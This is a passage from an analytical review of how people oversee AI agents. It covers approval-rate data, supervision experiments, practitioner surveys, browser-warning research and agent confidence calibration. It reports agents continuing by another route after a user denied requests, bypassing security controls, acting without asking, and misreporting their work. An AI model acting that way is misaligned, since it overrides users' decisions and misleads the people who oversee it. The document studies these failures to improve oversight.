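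- When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%).

Dissanayake and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive, and it calls for at least that much caution. Only 12 people contributed to the first figure and six to the second. The two groups also faced partly different tasks, which matters a great deal because success varies from 8% to 75% between tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people, an adjustment can only partly correct for it.

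The paper's counts also disagree slightly. The two groups add up to 13 successes, but elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 40% for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's figure becomes 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups might be due to chance.

Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure makes people alert and the alertness then wears off, their rate should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. A correct result straight after a failure may reassure people too much, but more likely the six people in that group happened to do badly.

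The 39% is also an imperfect baseline. Results for defects before and after a failure were practically the same (39% and 40%), but half of the "before" cases came from the second round. Everyone met the three types of task in the same order in both rounds, so the people in those cases had already seen a failure in the first round.

### Plans prevent problems more than they help people fix them

A person supervising an agent on the web may have only a few seconds before it clicks something, whereas programmers can take their time testing code. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person.

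The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies were not correspondingly better at intervening successfully once a problematic action was visible.

These two effects combine in a simple way:

uncorrected problems = problems that occur × (1 − share the person corrects)

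As an invented example, suppose an agent does something problematic in 40% of tasks and the supervisor corrects half of these. Then 20% of tasks end with an uncorrected problem. If planning cuts the problems to 20% of tasks and the supervisor still corrects half, the figure falls to 10%. Without a plan, the supervisor would have to correct 75% of the problems to achieve the same result. A company may find it much easier to get people to read a plan than to make them that much better at spotting problems during a run.

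In the earlier cost example, planning lowers b, the share of bad actions, and leaves the catch rate c roughly unchanged. The remaining bad actions could even become harder to catch, since people miss rare targets more often. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which is some evidence that people take plans seriously.

No strategy was best on all of the participants' ratings, and the clearest differences, which were in trust, depended on the context. Chen and colleagues also found in their qualitative data that controls alone were not enough, because whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell, during the run, that their judgement was needed. The silent defects pose the same problem, since a programmer who sees a check pass has no cue to stop and think about refunds.

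### Watching an agent compared with doing the task

Another experiment tested whether people notice more when they do a task themselves, using 22 participants and mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that steers users towards a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on another eight by watching a recording, which they could pause. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

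People avoided the dark pattern more often when they were supervising. Averaged over the 16 patterns, the avoidance rate rose from 72% to 85%. The rate rose for ten patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two.

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
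| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so the individual rows are imprecise. For instance, the fall from 40% to 25% in the registration row could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. When tested without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five: pre-selected options, confusing questions, forced disclosure, hidden information and supposedly compulsory registration. These were also the five that caught out most people working alone. On these five, avoidance averaged 54% when people supervised the agent and 33% when they worked alone. On the other 11, supervised avoidance averaged 98%, but the agent might have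 done as well without a supervisor.

Skipping a task also counted as avoiding the dark pattern. Participants often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, without having identified any manipulation. This is a reasonable precaution, but every site contained a dark pattern, so the experiment could not measure how often participants would have stopped a harmless purchase for the same reason.

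However, supervising the agent narrowed participants' view of the page, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling. When supervising, participants reported that they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is small, but a possible reason emerged in the interviews. Several people had looked only at the product the agent selected and overlooked the alternatives. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the site that the bags might be a smaller size.

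Supervisors also had to follow two panels, one showing the agent's account of its plan and the other its actions. Eight of the 22 described switching back and forth, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Unless something looked wrong, they mostly let the agent carry on. But when the system explicitly asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they nearly always examined it. This is more encouraging than the results for approval requests in coding sessions, but these participants saw few such requests and had no other work to do.

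### What single prompts measure better

Experiments on a whole task explain some failures that experiments on a single approval request can't. Anthropic's tester experiment shows who allowed the dangerous command, but not whether they had read or understood it. Dissanayake and colleagues could distinguish a programmer who never tested refunds from one who tested them and misread the answer. More tests would do little to help the second programmer.

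During a whole task, an agent can also cause harm without triggering an approval prompt. If it leaves a pre-ticked box alone, or omits a subtraction in a file the user has already allowed it to edit, there may be no separate action for a policy trigger to catch. An experiment that starts with an approval request assumes that something has already drawn a person's attention to the right place. It also cannot show whether better planning would have prevented the request.

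Single prompts, however, are much better for estimating how often people stop a particular bad action. With 71 cases from 36 people, the estimate for silent defects has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way, compared with about two for Anthropic's testers. It is also easier to count false rejections of single actions, as Yan did, partly because denying a command is a clear decision, while a programmer who questions the agent about correct code might be wasting time or doing the job well.

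A single planted prompt can also come late in a long session, after dozens of harmless ones. None of the whole-task experiments could show what happens to a reviewer's attention after 50 requests. Most or all of their tasks contained a defect or dark pattern, so they also could not reproduce the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Programmers recognised 45% of silent defects, while testers approving commands caught 13.6%. This difference is therefore not evidence that supervising a whole task works three times as well as approving commands. The programmers faced an agent that was wrong most of the time, and checking its code was a large part of their assignment.

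## Usage records, interviews and surveys

In the experiments so far, people did tasks that researchers had set, usually for a few hours at most. Records from real products cover people's own projects over months. But researchers didn't plant the dangerous actions in these records, so nobody knows how many there were or how many of them users caught. Interviews and surveys add people's own accounts of what they do, which aren't always accurate.

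### What Claude Code users approve

The largest set of records comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%, so the share of prompts denied had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of users may also have changed, since some had moved to the automatic checker and no longer saw most prompts.

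The 97% covers only the requests that still reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is nearly as broad as allowing every shell command, because a script can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, as their total of 48% suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

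The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. If a user had a broad Python rule, an agent could delete the three remote branches from inside a script without the user seeing a request. Anthropic ignores these rules while its automatic checker is on, but they apply again when the user returns to manual approval.

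### What an approval rate can show

Suppose that users receive 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and deny 30. If they catch dangerous actions at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, on average fewer than one of the 30 denials will concern a dangerous action. The approval rate would still be 97% if the 30 denials included all five.

| | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests denied, of 5 | 0.68 | 5 |
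| Acceptable requests denied, of 995 | 29.32 | 25 |
| False rejection rate | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

In the symbols of the earlier cost model:

share denied = b·c + (1 − b)·f

When the share of dangerous requests b is tiny, the catch rate c has almost no effect on the overall approval rate. The approval rate would limit the catch rate only if dangerous requests outnumbered denials. For example, if 6% of requests were dangerous and users denied 3% of all requests, they could have caught at most half of the dangerous ones.

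Many users may well approve requests by reflex, as Anthropic suggests, but the 97% approval rate it cites is poor evidence of this. In the example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests, which is more than real users do. A denial also isn't always a judgement about danger, since a user may just want the agent to try something else.

Users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of plans. Part of this gap could arise because a plan contains many decisions, any of which a user might object to. If a user objects to 3% of individual decisions and a plan contains 16 unrelated ones, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. People may still read plans more closely than commands, but that can't be inferred from these two percentages alone.

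Comparing how often users deny risky commands and harmless ones would be more informative, because a reviewer who clicks by reflex would deny both equally rarely. Anthropic's article doesn't break down denials by risk.

### Experienced users switch prompts off and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

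Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

Part of the rise in interruptions could come from users switching off prompts. These users can no longer stop the agent by clicking "deny" and have to interrupt it instead, so the same objections could be counted as interruptions rather than denials without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions presumably find that the product suits them, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

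The reasons for interrupting are also mostly about getting the work done. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, the user had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed their request (5%). Preventing damage was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

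Long runs are also harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching.

Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is roughly right, a company could have a person review every irreversible action, and that would be fewer than one in 100 tool calls.

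### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The records that come closest to measuring harm are from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how severe the harm was, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and the other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

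Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic checker. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

People chose which system to use, because the checker did not become the default until August. Those who switched it on may have worked on different projects or given clearer instructions. This self-selection could make the checker look better or worse than it is, and Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for it.

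The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system handles 10,000 sessions. If Anthropic flags 100 of the manual ones, about six contain serious harm. If it flags 300 of the automatically checked ones, about seven do, so the checker would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Automatically checked sessions could be flagged more often if a blocked attempt at a dangerous action is enough to get a session flagged. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions behind either percentage.

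The automatic checker's main known weakness is misjudging consent. A grading model asked how explicitly the user wanted the action could make the same mistake, and would then leave out the harm that the checker let through. Having people grade a sample would help show whether this happens.

Even at face value, the 6.3% presumably includes users whose broad rules let commands run without a prompt, so it doesn't show that people looked at a harmful request and approved it. The comparison is best read as one between two ways of using the product, including the shortcuts people take with each. It is useful to a company choosing a default, but it doesn't measure how well people judge requests.

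### How practitioners say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns they had found. They put the questions on permissions to the 107 respondents who had seen an agent ask for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

Of the respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Many looked at only one part of the request, such as the file it named (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

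How carefully respondents reviewed a request depended mainly on the action requested. Three quarters checked more closely when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

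These are sensible rules of thumb, but they depend on the reviewer recognising the type of action, which a script can hide. Read-only access can also do harm, since an agent that can read a password file may be able to send its contents elsewhere later.

One third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. A third interviewee described skipping review altogether with three hours left to deliver.

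People also run short of time to read the agent's reasons. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut this reading short or skipped it because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely turned a user into a maintainer of the AI. People who skip the reasons avoid being persuaded by wrong ones, but they also miss claims worth checking.

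Several interviewees had trouble even when they did pay attention. One refused a series of requests while debugging, but the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Another let an agent work in a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. The first case shows that the "deny" button can mean either "don't run this command" or "don't try to achieve this at all". Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

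The respondents were volunteers from professional networks and online communities, so the sample may over-represent people with strong views about permissions. More importantly, they reported on their own diligence, and nobody checked their answers against what they had clicked.

### Oversight before and after the run

People supervise agents in more ways than by approving requests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and sorted their oversight work into four forms. Developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, planned the task with it, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the result. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the order of the four forms partly reflects the questions.

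The developers put much of their effort into planning. They broke tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, argued with the agent about the design and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. They rarely monitored a run, because small tasks finished quickly and redirecting an agent halfway through often failed. One developer found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

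Reviewing the result was the work they discussed most, and they found it hard because they had not written the code. Some read every line when the code had to fit into a larger system. Others relied on shortcuts, which other studies give reason to doubt:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. But in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions, agents that strayed further from their plans wrote reports that resembled the plans more.
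- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. All the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted passed the supplied checks.
- They glanced over summaries, file lists and method names. This can reveal a missing file but not a wrong comparison sign.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

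Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. As with two human reviewers, agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see such shortcuts as a necessary response to more output than anyone can inspect, not as laziness. This is fair, but a shortcut that is reasonable on average can still fail in the rare case that matters most. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most worked at firms that gave them generous access to AI tools. Most of the developers used agents every day, so less experienced users may well rely on shortcuts more.

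### Failures that people may never notice

Interviews can only collect failures that somebody noticed and remembers. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on memory by searching 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. An automatic classifier found 6,623 such cases, which they sorted into 23 categories.

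The most common complaint was that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%). The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the agreed plan (11.5%) and misreported what it had done (10.3%). In one case of misreporting, the agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one had not changed.

The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on the posts. Each person rated five categories for how serious and how noticeable the failure would be. Across the 23 categories, people expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). Examples of such failures include bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and giving other agents too much power. Approval requests don't help with the second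 of these because the agent fails to make one.

People rated imagined cases, with only 14 to 17 people per category, and they may assume that anything frightening is also hidden. Five of 17 people said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, but it may have happened to others without their finding out.

Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure when asked to recall one before seeing any scenarios, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that category had experienced it. How often a failure was recalled or mentioned on Reddit was practically unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Incidents collected in interviews can therefore show that a failure happens, but not how common it is.

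A user can also be unhappy with an action that went well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted it to ask first when it emailed a professor, rating that wish 4.65 out of 5. Some regretted that an agent had acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues link this to actions that are irreversible and visible to other people. That explanation is plausible, but a study with one email task and 20 computer science students barely tests it.

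### What happened with browser warnings

Security researchers faced a similar problem with web browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The share who clicked through varied tenfold, although many experts had believed that users ignored such warnings.

| Warning | Browser | Clicked through |
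|---|---|---|
| Harmful software | Firefox | 7.2% |
| Fake site that steals passwords | Firefox | 9.1% |
| Fake site that steals passwords | Chrome | 18.0% |
| Harmful software | Chrome | 23.2% |
| Connection may not be private | Firefox | 33.0% |
| Connection may not be private | Chrome | 70.2% |

Warnings about harmful software and fake sites were almost always right, but warnings about the connection often came from legitimate sites that were badly configured, much as most approval requests concern harmless actions. People behaved as if they had learned the difference.

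Users also seemed to become habituated to warnings they saw often. Chrome users clicked through the warning for the most common connection error 81.8% of the time, often in under two seconds. For expired certificates, a less common error, the rate was 57.4% and people took longer. The two errors differ in other ways, so frequency may not fully explain the gap. The gap also suggests that some people were reading the warnings, which an overall rate could not have shown.

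Part of the gap between the browsers arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome asked every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. This person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Claude Code's "don't ask again" rules also reduce repeat prompts, so two products could report very different approval rates for identical behaviour.

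The design of a warning also affected whether people heeded it. Two years later, *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, described a new Chrome warning with simpler text, a bright button for leaving and a much less prominent way to continue. After its release, the share of connection warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Their understanding barely improved, so the design worked mainly by steering them towards the safe choice.

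That method transfers only partly to agents. Leaving a website that turns out to be safe usually does little harm, but an agent can't do its job if the user denies most of its requests. A design that makes "deny" more attractive would raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. It makes sense for a short list of dangerous actions, but much less sense for every shell command.

The browser research also suggests that people heed warnings less in a laboratory than in the field. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt describe, 80% of people clicked through a Firefox connection warning, compared with 33% in the field. Almost half of the participants said they did so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The warning's wording changed between the two measurements, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a similar effect may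 have lowered the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

### Where people's accounts match the records

Users' accounts and usage records both indicate that familiarity reduces scrutiny. A third of Salerno's respondents admitted that familiarity made them less careful, and in Claude Code the use of full automatic approval doubles with experience. Both sources also indicate that people notice trouble when a run is slow. Dhanorkar's developers took an unusually long run as a sign that something was wrong, and slow or stuck agents are a leading reason for interruptions in Anthropic's records. This evidence is at least as consistent with people glancing over when a task drags on as with people watching closely.

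A careful reader would also approve nearly everything, so the high approval rate is consistent with 47.7% saying they read requests carefully. The limits people describe conflict more clearly with the rules they write. Most of Salerno's respondents say they would never let an agent see sensitive data, but a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent read every file the user can read, unless something else confines it. If Claude Code's users held the same views as the survey's respondents, and if 48% of them have such broad rules, at least 9.7% would have a rule that permits what they say they would never allow. They may not know this, because the rule mentions only Python.

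People also rate their own attention and understanding highly. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions and 73.0% said they fully understood what agents did. But almost half of the people interviewed at length described their understanding as partial or absent. In Yan's experiment, people felt equally in control under designs that let through very different amounts of overreach.

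Complaints about how often agents ask don't match how users behave. In the Reddit posts, Mittal and colleagues found 276 cases of agents that took a consequential step without asking and only 81 of agents that asked too much. Yet many Claude Code users switch the questions off. People are more likely to write a post about a deleted database than about a tedious prompt, which may explain most of the mismatch. Users can also want fewer questions in general and still be angry when an agent doesn't ask before a consequential step.

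Click records don't show which users understood what they approved, and a survey months later relies on memory. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, avoided both problems by asking over 6,000 people for their reasons just after they had responded to a real warning. A coding agent could similarly ask users, after a small sample of approvals, what the command they had just allowed would do.

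## How accurate agents' own confidence is

Claude Code users approve about 97% of requests, so they would benefit from a signal that identified the few worth reviewing carefully. An agent's confidence score could be that signal if it fell when the agent was about to make a mistake. Researchers have mostly measured agents' confidence in whole tasks and compared it with results from tests or answer keys, so less is known about how well an agent can judge whether its user wanted a particular action. On whole tasks, most agents overestimate how often they will succeed.

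### Ways to obtain a score

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, either as it works or in a separate session where it assesses the work. Developers can do this with any model. But the number is generated text like the rest of the output, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

Software can also estimate a model's confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the tokens it chose had high probabilities, the software reports high confidence. This measures how predictable the wording was. In the branch example, the model may assign `origin` a very high probability after `git push`, but that doesn't show whether the user wanted remote branches deleted. Some AI companies also don't share these probabilities.

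Comparing repeated answers means running the same task several times and counting how often the results agree. If eight of ten runs choose the same three branches to delete, the confidence is 80%. This multiplies the computation required, and the same misunderstanding may affect all ten runs. Each run also needs its own copy of the project, because otherwise the first run would delete the branches before the others could find them.

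A developer can instead train a separate estimator, a small program that predicts from a run's trace whether the run succeeded. It is trained on finished runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. It can learn that a particular model's stated confidence of 90% usually corresponds to a 60% chance of success, but it may predict poorly on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three methods on difficult questions, most of which needed long web searches. At the end of a run, asking the model for its confidence worked best overall. The stated confidence of five open-weight models had an average AUROC of 0.85 (0.5 is chance). Comparing eight runs came close and occasionally did better, while token probabilities usually did worse.

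### One answer and a long task

Recent models are fairly well calibrated on single answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83% of the time with an ECE of 0.09.

A long task offers many chances to fail. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An agent that reported 98% confidence in the whole task because its latest step looked fine would overstate its chances by about 62 percentage points.

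Agents often repair their mistakes, so this calculation can be too pessimistic. But later steps can also make a mistake harder to notice. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks the wrong tool early on. Every later step may be sensible given the one before, and the agent ends up highly confident in a wrong result.

Agents also change their approach during a run. On one set of web-search questions, Li and colleagues detected at least one change in 87% of runs and an average of 8.5 changes per run. The confidence an agent reports mid-run therefore often concerns an approach it is about to drop. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who later became an ambassador. It reported 70% confidence in its first search, which led nowhere, and 55% in the search that produced the right name.

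Halfway through the runs, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. None of the measures had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. Restarting finished runs that ended with low confidence produced more correct answers than making agents stop and rethink whenever their confidence dipped, and took a similar number of steps. Restarting suits web searches, which change nothing, but it does not undo actions such as deleting a branch.

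Confidence was more informative during command-line tasks, where three models' confidence had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest that changes to files make it harder for an agent to switch approach, so its early confidence is more likely to be about the approach it ends up using.

### A hundred software tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems. A typical solution changed about 107 lines across four files. For each task, one agent wrote a patch (proposed code changes), and another agent using the same model estimated its chance of success. The second agent could read the project but not run any code.

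The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it and after the patch was finished. In one version of the final review, they told the assessing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
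| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The scores also did a poor job of separating correct patches from faulty ones. For scores given after the work, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these is distinguishable from chance. A reviewer who started with the lowest-rated patches would have found faults barely faster than one who picked patches at random.

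The Brier score, which penalises both kinds of weakness, was 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude after a standard review. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three and better than the best score from the bug-seeking reviews, 0.26.

All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, even though the models had less information. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but one case shows how a finished patch might mislead. Before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the assessing agent estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the solution depended on knowing the exact name of an outside setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. People reviewing agents' traces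 also accepted wrong results because the process looked reasonable.

### Falling confidence during the work

Estimates fell as the work went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It rose back to 61% once the patch was finished.

Such a fall happened in both successful and failed runs, so it is not a reliable warning for a reviewer. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. By the last checkpoint, its average estimate had gone from far too high to ten points too low, but its AUROC was only 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but with only 22 successes this may not mean much.

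### Why looking for bugs helped

A standard reviewing agent tended to list a patch's good features and seldom tried to prove the patch wrong. In one task, a library website had to show an additional identifier for books. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the standard agent gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-seeking agent followed the data further and found that the code preparing the response would leave out the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance of working, and the patch failed.

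Such discoveries should lower the estimates for failing patches more than those for working ones. This seems to have happened with Claude and Gemini. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failing patches and eight on working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and five, though neither difference was statistically significant.

GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failing patches and 11 on working ones. Nearly all the estimates had been too high, so lowering them improved the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. But they were no better than before at ranking working patches above failing ones. Subtracting 11 points from every estimate would have had much the same effect without the extra review.

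Kaddour and colleagues also rescaled GPT's ordinary scores using the known results, which cut the ECE to 0.01. Because the scores distinguish so weakly between successes and failures, rescaling mostly moves them all towards the overall success rate of 35%. The rescaled scores are well calibrated but no more useful for deciding what to check.

Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these predictions were right. When reviewing for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Reviewers may therefore have more reason to look closely when models disagree than to relax when they agree.

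### What a confidence cut-off lets through

Suppose a company's software used these scores to accept any patch rated at least 0.7 and send the rest to a developer. The three models' average success rate was 28%, so about 72 of 100 patches would fail. The standard review scored 72% of failing patches at 0.7 or higher (the match with the failure rate is a coincidence), and the bug-seeking review scored 45% of them that high.

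accepted failures = failing patches × share of them rated at least 0.7

| | Standard review | Bug-seeking review |
|---|---|---|
| Failing patches accepted automatically | 72 × 0.72 ≈ 52 | 72 × 0.45 ≈ 32 |
| Failing patches sent to a developer | 20 | 40 |

Only 28 patches worked, so at least 52 of the 80 patches the software accepted after standard reviews would be faulty (65%), as would at least 32 of the 60 it accepted after bug-seeking reviews (53%). If the scores were calibrated, the faulty share could not exceed 30%. The faulty patches that the software accepts never reach a person, so a careful developer at the end of the process can't catch them.

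Bug-seeking reviews cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. For 100 patches, that is $29 more, or about $1.50 for each additional faulty patch held back. This is cheap, but a developer still has to find the fault. A stricter cut-off would hold back more faulty patches, but it would also hold back many working ones, because the reviews are so weak at telling the two apart.

The example uses averages across the three models. A team using only one of them could get quite different results, especially with Gemini, whose scores clustered near 100% whether or not the patch worked.

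### Estimating confidence from the whole trace

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair agents' confidence with a trained estimator, in a method they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It takes the token probabilities from every step of a run and condenses them into 48 features, which describe:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it fluctuates within a step
- how confident the model was in the first and last steps
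- the shape of the run, such as its number of steps

The estimator then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)

Here each x is a feature, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The estimator learns only the weights and the constant, so a few hundred labelled runs can be enough to train it. More complex estimators gave less stable results with so little data. A reduced version drops the features that contribute little.

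The table compares the reduced version with asking the agent how confident it is. SimpleQA has factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions written by experts. The agents could write code and use tools to answer them.

| Test | ECE, asking | ECE, estimator | AUROC, asking | AUROC, estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
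| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved substantially, but part of the improvement is easy to achieve. On GPQA, rescaling the token probabilities of the last step alone reduced the ECE to 0.139. Using the rest of the trace helped more with discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, the estimator's Brier score of 0.09 suggests that the agents succeeded only about one time in ten. If so, an estimator that always gave 10% would be almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC of 0.644 shows that the actual estimator distinguished successes from failures only a little better than chance.

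The weights did not always work well on other tasks. An estimator trained on SimpleQA did well on another set of factual questions, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.304, three times that of an estimator trained on GPQA. One trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Training on seven sets of questions at once worked better. The resulting estimator had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that was not in its training data, compared with 0.142 for an estimator trained on GAIA. Its discrimination was slightly worse, at 0.647 against 0.686.

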